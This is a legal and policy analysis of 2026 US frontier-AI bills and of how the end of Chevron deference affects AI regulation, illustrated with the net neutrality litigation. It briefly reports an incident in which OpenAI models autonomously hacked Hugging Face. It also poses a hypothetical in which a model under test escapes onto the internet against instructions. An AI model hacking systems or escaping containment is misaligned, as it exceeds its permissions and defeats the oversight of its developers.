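In 2026 members of Congress wrote several detailed bills on frontier AI, some within weeks, but Congress had not passed any of them by early December. That weakens the accountability argument for Loper Bright, which depends on elected legislators acting when judges stop agencies from stretching an old statute.

Congress has enacted narrower AI laws. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 coordinates federal research, and annual defense bills have dealt with the military's use of AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. It also gives online platforms 48 hours to remove such an image after the victim complains. This law is close to what supporters of Loper Bright want, because it specifies the forbidden conduct and leaves judges little to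 interpret. But Congress already knew exactly what harm it wanted to stop, and it is harder to write a law that specific about models that do not exist yet.

No federal statute requires developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. By June 2026, broader efforts to legislate had repeatedly "tripped up over one political obstacle or another", according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). Congress has had many proposals. Bullock counted more than 80 in the spring of 2024, and *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported dozens more in both chambers by September 2026.

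### The bills of 2026

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the main effort in the House, a 269-page discussion draft released on June 4 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. It also covered AI's effects on workers. AI safety groups immediately attacked a clause that would have displaced some state laws.

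Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill that dealt only with frontier AI, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Its six sponsors were evenly split between the parties. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and place heavier duties on bigger developers. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), any company that used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks by the time it was released. If the company also had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, it would have to follow a published safety plan and undergo an annual audit. The very largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed private assessor to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

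Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A single incident would count as a catastrophe if it caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, which is a fairly low threshold.

The change from June to July shows that legislators can correct a draft quickly. The June revenue test could have missed a laboratory that spent billions of dollars on AI but sold little. The July bill also counts spending and sets a much lower revenue threshold.

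On the same day, a bipartisan group introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". The group was responding to an incident in which OpenAI's models, acting on their own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

After that, progress slowed. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted a committee to amend the bill and vote on it in September. He also hoped to add rules on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. In early September, LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still listed no action since the House had sent the bill to two committees in July.

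In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different approach. Developers would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. The senators had published no text by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays Reuters reporting. Cruz had canceled a committee session planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

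Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the magazine Reason.

The bills became stronger after the November elections. On November 19, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs promised that the act was "built to adapt as the technology changes", in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The act's full draft followed in early December, along with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act.

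*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Trahan's is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities.

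The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. At the pace METR measured, AI time horizons would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. That delay would come on top of the time Congress took to pass the bill.

Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, and the sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then take control, and Thune and Cruz will lose the posts that let them decide what the Senate and its Commerce Committee take up. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to replace Cruz and has already set out six principles for AI law in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

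Even so, Democrats cannot pass an AI law alone. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Of the three leading bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and it has just one. Obernolte was still talking to Trahan in early December but had not formally joined the revised version of their bill.

### Who advises Congress on technology?

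Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study new technologies and lay out policy options for members. Its board had equal numbers from both parties. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the office, which cost a little over $20 million a year. House Republicans also cut committee staff by about a third. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

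Other bodies have taken over parts of the job and give Congress a good deal of help. The Government Accountability Office began doing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and explains existing law. Fellowship programs place engineers and scientists in congressional offices, but only for about a year, so a fellow may leave just as a bill reaches a vote.

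Reviving the old office would help Congress with lasting questions, such as how to judge whether a safety test is reliable. But it might not help Congress keep up with AI, because the office's major studies often took more than a year, and a study of current models' abilities could be out of date by the time it was published.

Members also vary in how much they know about AI. Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Beyer has taken graduate courses in machine learning. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Schiff calls himself "far from an expert" after four years of talking to experts and companies, and doubts that all his colleagues have made the same effort. Members have more staff than judges do, but those staff must divide their attention between AI bills and many other subjects, including health care, energy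 and the budget.

The FRONTIER Act seems to have been written by people who understand AI. Its definition of training includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, so a developer could not evade the computing threshold by doing most of the training after the first run. The legal drafting is less careful. The bill numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 but refers to them elsewhere by letter. For example, the clause about changing the threshold cites "subsection (l) of section 2", which does not exist. L is the twelfth letter and the threshold is in paragraph 12, so a judge could easily work out what the drafters meant. Committees usually fix such mistakes, but the bill had not reached that stage.

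### Has Loper Bright changed how bills are written?

There is little evidence either way. The *FRONTIER Act* defines "frontier model" with a number instead of adopting Bullock's proposal to let the Commerce Department define it, but it explicitly delegates several other choices. The new Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and decide by rule when a change to a model counts as a "substantial modification" that requires a new report. That delegation would largely settle who decides how to treat a model that a company has fine-tuned on chemistry papers. Agencies have usually won cases about this kind of delegation.

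However, Congress was writing clauses like these long before 2024, including the one that let the Labor Department define companionship services. Another bill, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, would require a federal commission to set disclosure requirements within a year, and a drafter might easily have written that under Chevron too. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention requiring courts to defer to the Under Secretary, and Bullock notes that most earlier attempts to write Chevron into law failed.

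The bill also leaves gaps. It would require developers to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model but does not define the phrase, and its rulemaking section gives the Under Secretary no general power to define terms. Suppose a model under test gets onto the internet against instructions, and engineers stop it ten minutes later. A court would have to find the best reading of "loss of control" to decide whether the company should have reported this, and the Under Secretary's view would get only Skidmore respect. The sponsors call the rulemaking power "narrow". Keeping it narrow may help win votes, but it leaves more for judges to decide.

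A duty of care, like the one discussed in the Senate talks, would probably give judges even more to do. If the statute only required developers to take care, courts would decide what that meant case by case, much as they do with negligence. If it let an agency specify the precautions, judges would mostly review the agency's reasons. That choice would matter more than whether the drafters had Loper Bright in mind.

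The FRONTIER Act is also meant to make agencies faster. It gives the Under Secretary 180 days to issue three sets of rules, all through notice and comment. Agencies rarely meet such deadlines, so the rules would probably be late. But the bill itself lists the main contents of a safety plan and generally gives large developers a year to publish one. That duty would take effect even if the rules were not ready.

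### A threshold that goes out of date

The number in the FRONTIER Act, 10^26 operations, is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Models trained with more operations are usually more capable, and developers can estimate the total before training begins. Biden's 2023 order and several earlier bills used the same number.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan credited much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms, and said public estimates of the models' training computation were usually too high.

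If Kaplan's totals count computation the way the bill does, most of those models would fall outside the FRONTIER Act as introduced. Anthropic would still be covered if it had trained even one model above the threshold. But the bill requires a safety plan only for "frontier models", and its emergency power to suspend a model applies only to them. The company could therefore have to publish a plan for an older, less capable model but not for its best one.

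The gap could widen quickly. If the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, when the Under Secretary would first have to review the threshold. The threshold would then be nine times too high to catch a model of that ability.

Legislators could write the definition in other ways, and each would raise a different question in court.

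| Definition | Example | Could it cover a dangerous model below 10^26 operations? | What a court would mainly ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number that only Congress can change | S. 2938 (2025) | Only if Congress changed the law | What counts as training computation? |
| A number that an official can raise | FRONTIER Act | No | Is the increase within the official's power, and do the reasons support it? |
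| A term that an agency defines | Bullock's proposal | Yes | Is the definition within the agency's discretion, and do the reasons support it? |
| Abilities that an agency specifies | AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes | Do those abilities relate to the risks in the statute, and is the evidence sound? |

A fixed computation threshold gives developers the clearest notice, but it can still cause disputes. A developer might use a huge model to write training examples for a smaller one. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention the computation used to write the examples, so a judge would have to decide whether that computation counts toward the smaller model's total. If the total was still below 10^26, the developer would win, however dangerous the model was.

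Some drafters have tried to keep the number current while leaving Congress in control of it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have had the Commerce Secretary recommend changes at least every two years, based on what models could do. Both approaches leave the decision to elected legislators, but neither would help much if Congress was too slow to act.

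The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary change the computation threshold, but only to "increase" it. The drafters presumably expected frontier models to use more and more computation and wanted to spare smaller developers. Yet the bill also tells the Under Secretary to choose the level "best calculated" to cover the models that present catastrophic risk. If the Under Secretary used that phrase to justify lowering the threshold to 10^25, a developer could sue, citing the word "increase", and would almost certainly win. Chevron deference would not have changed the result, because the text is clear. Courts would review an increase more leniently, but the Under Secretary would struggle to justify one while some of the best models were already below the threshold.

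A definition based on a model's abilities comes closest to what Congress cares about. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a 2026 House bill, would require a cabinet secretary to set "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. A judge would probably uphold a threshold based on a model's ability to help with biological weapons if the tests were sound. A threshold that covered every model able to write computer code might look more like replacing the statute than applying it.

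If Congress listed the dangerous abilities, judges would have to interpret the list, and the list might cover too much. Reason's article on the Sanders–Casar bill argues that the bill's ban would reach AI systems already in use. Developers also cannot be sure what a model can do until they have trained and tested it, so if a law required tests only for dangerous models, no one would know which models to test.

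Congress could avoid much of this by using computation or spending to decide which developers must test their models, and then using the models' abilities to decide what happens next. If an agency could raise or lower both thresholds, as the EU's regulator can with its own computing threshold, it could respond to more efficient training without waiting for a new law. Bullock's proposal would allow this. But a later administration could use the same discretion to exempt the models Congress had been worried about.

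### Could a shock make Congress act?

Supporters of Loper Bright can reply that Congress moves quickly when it has to. It passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2008 it approved a $700 billion bank rescue less than three weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

Drug safety may be the best comparison. In 1937 a company sold a medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The following June, Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Legislators had been arguing over drug bills since 1933, so they already had a text to work from. The AI bills of 2026 could give Congress a similar starting point even if none passes soon.

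The Hugging Face incident was a smaller shock. The "kill switch" bill came soon afterward, but more than four months later Congress had not passed a law in response. In September, Schiff was still asking whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". The incident apparently did not frighten enough members to overcome their disagreements about what the law should do, though a worse accident might.

Waiting for a crisis before legislating is a poor way to deal with catastrophic risk, because the first serious warning could be the catastrophe itself. Congress might also write a rushed law in broad terms and leave courts to decide much later what it meant. After 2001, for example, the government relied on a section of the Patriot Act to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the section had never authorized this.

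## Does less deference give AI developers more certainty?

Less deference probably gives AI developers more certainty after a court has interpreted a statute, but less before. If Congress passes an AI law, or an agency applies an old one to AI, developers will want to know what it requires before they spend money on complying. Under Chevron deference, they could usually expect an agency's rule to survive in court, but a new administration might replace it with the opposite rule. Now a court's interpretation normally lasts until Congress changes the law or a higher court disagrees, but developers will find it hard to predict that interpretation before the court rules.

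The majority in Loper Bright thought Chevron deference made the law less certain. It wrote that Chevron left people who tried to plan around agencies in "an eternal fog of uncertainty". Justice Gorsuch, who also worried about fair notice, called the effect "regulatory whiplash". Crowell & Moring's *The Supreme Court's Double Hammer to Agencies* (2024), published about two weeks after the decision, predicted that agencies would stop "flip-flopping" after elections. Under Chevron, companies routinely lobbied friendlier administrations to replace one permissible reading of a statute with another. An agency can't make that change once a court has decided which reading is best.

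Crowell & Moring also saw reasons to expect less certainty. Two courts might find different best readings of the same statute, and the agency might then have to run a national program differently in different regions. Companies could also challenge old rules that had seemed safe for years.

### The net neutrality reversals

Critics of Chevron often cite the dispute over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block, slow down or favor particular websites and services. The dispute depended on two definitions in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. A "telecommunications service", such as an ordinary phone call, carries information the user chooses, between points the user chooses, without changing it. An "information service" offers "a capability" for tasks such as storing, processing or retrieving information over a telecommunications link.

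Companies that provide telecommunications services are common carriers. They must charge reasonable rates, treat customers equally and let other carriers connect to their networks. Companies that provide only information services have none of these duties. The FCC's power to require net neutrality therefore depended on which kind of service broadband was.

In the 1990s most people reached the internet by dialing a separate internet provider over their phone line. The FCC called internet access an information service and the phone line a telecommunications service. Then cable companies began to sell the connection and the internet access together. In 2002 the FCC classified the combined service as an information service, and in 2005 the Supreme Court upheld that decision in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services*.

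The justices in Brand X disagreed about whether a cable company that sells internet access is "offering" only that finished product or also the data transmission inside it. The majority found the word ambiguous and deferred to the FCC's view that the company offers only the finished product. Justice Scalia, in dissent, said this was like a pizzeria that brings pizzas to people's homes denying that it offers delivery. The majority also held that an agency could depart not only from its own earlier reading of a statute but also from a court's, unless the court had found the text unambiguous.

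The FCC first tried to establish net neutrality without reclassifying broadband. According to Mondaq's *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down*, it issued voluntary guidelines in 2005 and tried to enforce them against a provider in 2008. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, threw out that attempt in 2010. In 2014 the court held that the FCC could impose net neutrality rules only on common carriers. The FCC then began changing how it classified broadband.

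| FCC decision | How it classified broadband | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable only) | Information service | Supreme Court upheld it under Chevron in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | D.C. Circuit upheld it under Chevron in 2016 |
| 2018 | Information service | D.C. Circuit upheld it under Chevron in 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Sixth Circuit struck it down without deference in 2025 |

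Each reversal followed a change in the president's party, while the relevant definitions stayed the same. The FCC adopted the last order in April 2024, two months before Loper Bright.

### How the Sixth Circuit ended them

Broadband companies challenged the FCC's 2024 order in several circuits, and a judicial panel assigned all the cases to the Sixth Circuit. There, three judges held in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) that broadband providers offer only an information service. "Applying Loper Bright means we can end the FCC's vacillations," they wrote.

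The Supreme Court had said in Loper Bright that its old rulings upholding "specific agency actions" under Chevron still stood. The companies argued that Brand X, one of those rulings, therefore barred the FCC from treating broadband as a telecommunications service. The judges disagreed, because Brand X had upheld the FCC's 2002 decision and they were reviewing a different one. They then interpreted the statute afresh and reached the same classification the FCC had chosen in 2002.

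The judges' main argument rested on the word "capability". The FCC said that Netflix and Amazon provide information, while a broadband company only carries it. The judges answered that a company provides an information service if it gives customers the ability to retrieve information, even if it doesn't process or store any itself. Broadband qualifies, they said, because it lets customers retrieve films from Netflix's servers. They supported this reading with dictionaries from the 1990s.

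The FCC reasonably replied that a telephone company would then provide an information service too, because callers get information from the people they call. The judges said the Act uses "information" more narrowly, to mean recorded knowledge, such as data on a computer. A phone company merely transmits what the speakers create. The FCC pointed out that customers also use the phone to reach stored data, such as voicemail. The judges treated voicemail as an extra that does not change what a phone company mainly sells.

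The judges found more support elsewhere in the 1996 law, where Congress refers to an information service "that provides access to the Internet". The FCC had drawn a similar distinction between "basic" and "enhanced" services in 1980, and had classified internet access as an information service for almost 20 years after the Act. The judges acknowledged the FCC's expertise in a complicated field but said it could not override the plain meaning of the statute. Calling the meaning plain is a little odd, since the Supreme Court had found a key term ambiguous in 2005 and the D.C. Circuit had since accepted both classifications. A company trying to predict the result in 2023 would have had good reason to be unsure.

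The part of the ruling about mobile internet may matter more for AI. A 1993 law makes mobile companies common carriers if their service connects to "the public switched network", and it tells the FCC to define that term by regulation. The FCC extended its definition to include internet addresses as well as phone numbers, partly because people now make calls through apps. The D.C. Circuit had accepted this definition in 2016. The Sixth Circuit held that the term meant the telephone network in 1993, and that the FCC's power to define it did not let the agency change that original meaning to suit new technology.

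This shows that a definition clause may not solve the problem of changing technology. Such a clause is still worth having, because the same circuit read one generously in its 2026 case about home care workers. One difference between the cases is that "the public switched network" already had an established meaning in the telephone industry when Congress used it. If Congress wants an agency to keep the meaning of "frontier model" current, it would be safer to say in the statute that the definition should change as models improve.

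### What was settled, and for whom

In the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025), Chris Linebaugh notes that before the ruling that struck down the federal net neutrality rules, no court had decided how to classify broadband without deferring to the FCC. The ruling left Congress free to replace those rules. Some earlier bills would have added modest net neutrality duties, while others would have made broadband a telecommunications service.

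California, Washington and New York already had their own net neutrality measures, and Linebaugh thinks the FCC probably cannot override them, because appeals courts have held that it cannot preempt state rules in an area it has no power to regulate. A national broadband company no longer has to worry much about the FCC changing its rules, but it may have to follow several state laws. AI developers could face the same trade-off, since states have passed differing AI laws too.

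Even the federal answer is less final than the judges made it sound. Their reading binds later panels in the Sixth Circuit but not other circuits, so a future FCC could issue another order and hope that a different court hears the challenge. Having to spend years on a rule with a poor chance of surviving is a real deterrent, but only Congress or the Supreme Court can rule out another attempt.

### Would an AI rule follow the same pattern?

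Some of this would probably happen again with AI. The FCC had to fit broadband into categories that Congress wrote in the dial-up era. An agency that used the 1938 ban on unfair practices to regulate frontier models would have a similar problem, and judges would again ask what the words meant when Congress chose them. The parties might also settle into opposite positions on AI, as they did on broadband, although several 2026 AI bills had sponsors from both.

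But the net neutrality dispute was unusually prone to reversals, because the Act has only two categories, with very different consequences. An AI safety law would more likely raise questions of degree, such as how many tests are enough. An administration could weaken a testing rule by accepting less evidence or raising a threshold, without reinterpreting the statute. Loper Bright does little to prevent such reversals, so it would give AI developers less stability than it gave broadband companies.

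The judges also had decades of FCC documents to consult, which an AI case would lack. If Congress passed a new AI statute, the first administration to interpret it might have a lasting advantage, because courts favor early readings.

Developers also plan over shorter periods than broadband companies do. A cable can stay useful for decades, so its owner cares a great deal about the rules ten years from now, but a frontier model may be out of date within a year. Its developer might prefer a quick answer, even if it could change after the next election, over a permanent one that takes three years of litigation.

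### How often did agencies reverse themselves?

If most agencies had behaved like the FCC, ending Chevron deference would have removed a large source of uncertainty. Bressman and Stack tested this by finding 96 decisions from 2004 to 2024 in which the D.C. Circuit upheld an agency's reading of a statute at Chevron's second step. The agencies in these cases knew they were free to adopt a different reading, so if Chevron encouraged such changes, these rules should have been among the most likely to change.

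Only three of them later went through an interpretive reversal, in which the agency adopted a reading wholly inconsistent with its earlier one. One was net neutrality, and another was a Labor Department rule that made some public-sector union bodies file financial reports. The Bush administration introduced that rule in 2003, and the Obama administration withdrew it in 2010. The third was an Education Department rule that judged career programs partly by their graduates' debts. The Trump administration rescinded it in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2023.

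Bressman and Stack suggest several reasons agencies seldom reversed themselves. Writing a rule is expensive, so an agency is reluctant to start again once a court has upheld the rule. An administration rarely undoes its own rules, and Congress rarely intervenes. An agency that does change course must also give good reasons under arbitrary-and-capricious review, and more detailed ones if people have come to rely on the old policy.

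The study probably undercounts the changes that matter to businesses. The Fish and Wildlife Service removed gray wolves from the endangered species list in some states, then in most of the country, and later put most of them back. The study does not count this as a reversal because the agency never changed its view of what the statute allowed. A rancher might still consider these changes reversals, and so might an AI developer whose model moved in and out of a testing requirement as officials adjusted a threshold.

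The count also includes only changes made after a court upheld an agency's reading of a statute. Bressman and Stack accept that the fishing rule in Loper Bright was a reversal, but that change came before the court's decision, so they don't count it. They looked at only one appeals court and left out agencies' decisions in individual cases. Rules upheld near the end of the period had little time to change. Bressman and Stack also seem to count net neutrality only once, although the D.C. Circuit upheld the 2015 rule and the FCC reversed that one too.

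Even so, agency reversals after a court victory seem to have been rare compared with losses in court. Suppose agencies announce 100 readings and someone challenges each one. Under Chevron, appeals courts upheld about 71 percent of the readings they reviewed. If agencies later reversed 3 percent of those, about 69 of the original 100 would last. At the recent win rate of 57 percent, only 57 would last, even if agencies reversed none of them. A developer that expected an agency's first reading to last would therefore have been right more often under Chevron.

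Even if the reversal rate were five times higher, about 60 readings would still have lasted. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different courts and years. If the true win rate is now 67 percent, the top of its margin of error, the gap almost disappears. The calculation also treats every reading as equally important.

### Can a few reversals scare off investors?

Richard Pierce, the law professor who considers ossification real, thinks a few large reversals can do serious damage. He had supported Chevron for decades, partly because it helped federal statutes mean the same thing across the country. *The Combination of Chevron and Political Polarity has Awful Effects* (Pierce 2021) explains why he changed his mind. As the parties moved further apart, each new president could use Chevron to reverse the government's most important policies, so companies and investors could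 no longer plan ahead. By his count, the FCC had changed its position on net neutrality four times in fifteen years. An investor who expects that to continue will discount the returns from building a network.

Bressman and Stack's count, published several years after Pierce wrote, does not refute him. A broadband company gains little from the stability of 93 other rules if its business depends on the one that keeps changing. Rules on frontier AI would attract as much political attention as net neutrality did, so they might well be among the exceptions.

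Jonathan Masur argued in a 2007 article, which Bressman and Stack quote, that companies may hold back investments whose value depends on a rule if the agency cannot commit to keeping it. Aaron Nielson found a hidden benefit in slow rulemaking for the same reason. A rule that takes years to make also takes years to repeal, so companies can rely on it more. If a rule required testing, an AI developer could then build a laboratory with some confidence that the requirement would last.

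An agency cannot undo a court's best reading of a statute by writing another rule, but that reading provides more certainty when it denies the agency a power than when it confirms one. If a court holds that an agency has no power to require safety tests, no later administration can require them under the same statute. But a ruling that the agency may require tests usually leaves a later administration free to drop the requirement if it gives good reasons. Even after such a ruling, a company that sells testing services to AI developers would risk losing business after every election.

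The FCC could have done something similar if it had won in 2025. The Communications Act lets it waive many common-carrier duties, and its 2024 order had already waived most of them. A later FCC that opposed net neutrality could have tried to waive more without reclassifying broadband. Deacon and Litman (2025), in *Two Takes on Administrative Change from the Roberts Court*, point to a tension in the Supreme Court's recent decisions. The justices distrust agencies that reinterpret statutes after an election, but have given presidents more power to remove agency heads so that policy can change.

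Pierce wanted the courts to replace Chevron with a form of Skidmore in which a policy would last until the agency produced strong data and analysis for changing it. That standard might suit AI, where new evidence about models arrives constantly. But Loper Bright did not satisfy him, and in *To Predict the Post-Chevron World, You Must Understand the Pre-Chevron World* (Pierce, 2025), he warned that the Court had created a legal environment that would lead to "many serious problems".

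### New sources of doubt

A second FCC case shows how long companies may wait to learn whether a rule will stand. The FCC had ordered phone companies to report breaches of their customers' personal information, and industry groups sued in 2024. A divided Sixth Circuit panel upheld the order in August 2025, with Judge Griffin, who had written the net neutrality opinion, dissenting in part (State Bar of Michigan, *e-Journal Summary*, 2025). The court did not decide whether to rehear the case until July 31, 2026 (Sixth Circuit, *Ohio Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, 2026). By then, the FCC had asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed its own order (Sixth Circuit, *Ohio Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, 2025). A developer subject to an AI incident-reporting rule could face a similar two-year wait.

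Conflicts between circuits could make the wait longer. Under Chevron, judges in Ohio and California could both accept an agency's reading of a law, but now each court may adopt a different one. The law firm Davis Polk expects more conflicts that only the Supreme Court can resolve (*Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations*). The Supreme Court hears few cases, so some conflicts may last for years.

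When several companies challenge the same federal rule, courts can partly avoid conflicting rulings by combining the cases in one circuit, as they did for net neutrality. This helps less when an agency sues companies one at a time. If the FTC accused two AI developers of releasing unsafe models, courts in different regions could disagree about what the law required. A developer that released the same model nationwide would probably have to follow the stricter interpretation.

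Old rules have also become easier to challenge in court. Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop, opened in 2018 and joined a lawsuit in 2021 against a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on the fees merchants pay on debit card purchases. Lower courts dismissed the case because the six-year limit for suing had passed. The Supreme Court revived it in 2024, holding that the six years ran from when the rule first harmed the truck stop. In August 2025 a federal judge in North Dakota found the rule unlawful, although the D.C. Circuit had upheld it under Chevron in 2014. The judge put the ruling on hold to allow an appeal.

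New AI companies start up all the time, so a federal AI rule might never become too old to challenge. Congress could prevent this by setting a deadline for challenges that runs from the date of the rule, as it did in the Clean Air Act.

An agency that updates an old rule may expose it to a new lawsuit. Bressman and Stack criticize the Sixth Circuit for treating Brand X as a ruling about one FCC order, because any amendment could then reopen a reading of the statute that the Supreme Court has already accepted. Linebaugh, writing for the Congressional Research Service, likewise concludes that existing orders upheld under Chevron may be safe, but new orders based on the same legal theory may not be. This risk could discourage agencies from adapting old rules to AI. It should be smaller for a rule first issued after 2024, because a court that upholds the rule will normally have decided the statute's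 best reading, and later panels in that circuit must follow that decision.

Appeals courts also disagree about how firmly to stand by their own earlier interpretations. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the full Fifth and D.C. Circuits have declined to give those interpretations especially strong protection, while five other circuits have given them more protection. More Chevron-era rules will be at risk if other courts follow the Fifth and D.C. Circuits.

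### What can a developer plan on?

Suppose a law requires developers to test "new models", and the agency that enforces it counts a fine-tuned model as new if its abilities have changed significantly. A developer can be confident that it must test a model it trains from scratch, because any sensible reading of the law covers that. It should also prepare to test fine-tuned versions while the agency's rule is in force, but it should be slower to build a costly permanent laboratory just for them, because it may not need one if it sues and wins.

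The court might decide that "new model" means only a model trained from scratch. Developers would have a clear and stable answer, but that answer could become dangerous if fine-tuning later made it easy to give a model skills useful for making weapons. Under Chevron, the agency could have adopted a broader reading if the text allowed it, but now Congress would have to amend the law.

Alternatively, the court might agree with the agency that changed abilities make a model new. That meaning would be just as fixed, but it would cover training methods invented after Congress passed the law. The net neutrality judges read "capability" broadly enough to cover streaming video, but refused to read "the public switched network" as including the internet. How well a fixed meaning applies to new technology therefore depends heavily on Congress's wording.

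A developer that benefited from the narrow reading could not count on it lasting. If a fine-tuned model that nobody had to test caused a serious accident, Congress or a state might change the law within weeks and leave the developer little time to comply.

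## Does ending deference favor deregulation?

Ending deference makes strict and lenient rules equally vulnerable in court. In practice, though, it favors deregulation where no rule exists yet, as is largely the case for frontier AI at the federal level.

People who call Loper Bright deregulatory may mean that fewer rules survive in court, that Democratic rules fare worse than Republican ones, or that judges have more room to follow their own preferences. Each claim needs its own evidence. Agencies have probably lost more often since 2024, but their losses do not always free a business from regulation. In a 2025 case that Shaw describes, an appeals court sided with the manufacturer 3M and struck down a tax rule about the prices that parts of one multinational company charge each other. But when the immigration authorities lose, the winner is usually an immigrant, and immigration accounted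 for 29 percent of the agency interpretations that Barnett, Boyd and Walker (2018) studied in *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics*.

### Repeals lose deference too

Chevron deference protected lenient readings as well as strict ones. In the 1984 case, an environmental group challenged a reading that made it easier for companies to alter their plants. Courts later used the doctrine to uphold both the FCC's lenient classification of broadband and its strict one. An agency that wants to loosen a rule by rereading a statute must now persuade a judge that its reading is the best one.

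*Trump bets Chevron's fall lets him rewrite rules for imperiled wildlife* (Stevenson, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a Biden-era limit on particle pollution, although Trump's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had switched sides and asked the court to use Loper Bright to strike the limit down. Commenting on the ruling, Kevin Minoli, who was the EPA's acting general counsel in Trump's first term, said he thinks people are wrong to assume that Loper Bright leaves an agency with little power when a law is unclear. He said courts will fill the gaps themselves and will sometimes decide in favor of regulation. The ruling is only modest evidence that ending deference is neutral between regulation and deregulation, because a position that an agency took in a lawsuit would seldom have earned Chevron deference anyway.

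### When the default is no rule

Elinson and Gould (2022) argue that conservatives needed Chevron less than people who want more regulation, because conservatives have many ways to deregulate, while supporters of regulation often face a gridlocked Congress. An administration that wants less regulation can drop proposals, stop enforcing old rules or write no new ones, and seldom needs a court to accept a new reading of a statute. For instance, no judge reviewed the FTC's view of the law when it set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing company.

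This argument is strongest in new fields. When a court strikes down an agency's action, the previous situation normally returns. Striking down a repeal restores the old rule, while striking down a new rule in an unregulated field leaves that field without one. Suppose courts strike down 43 percent of challenged actions, roughly the recent rate of agency losses, whether they tighten or loosen regulation. In a field with decades of rules, such as air pollution, this would save many old rules from repeal as well as block new ones, but in a field with no rules it could only block new ones.

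Presidents can also use Loper Bright selectively. In April 2025, Trump told agencies to review their regulations in light of that decision and other recent rulings so they could repeal unlawful ones. A president who thought the best reading of a statute required more regulation could order a review too, but agencies would then have to write new rules and defend them.

### The wildlife rule

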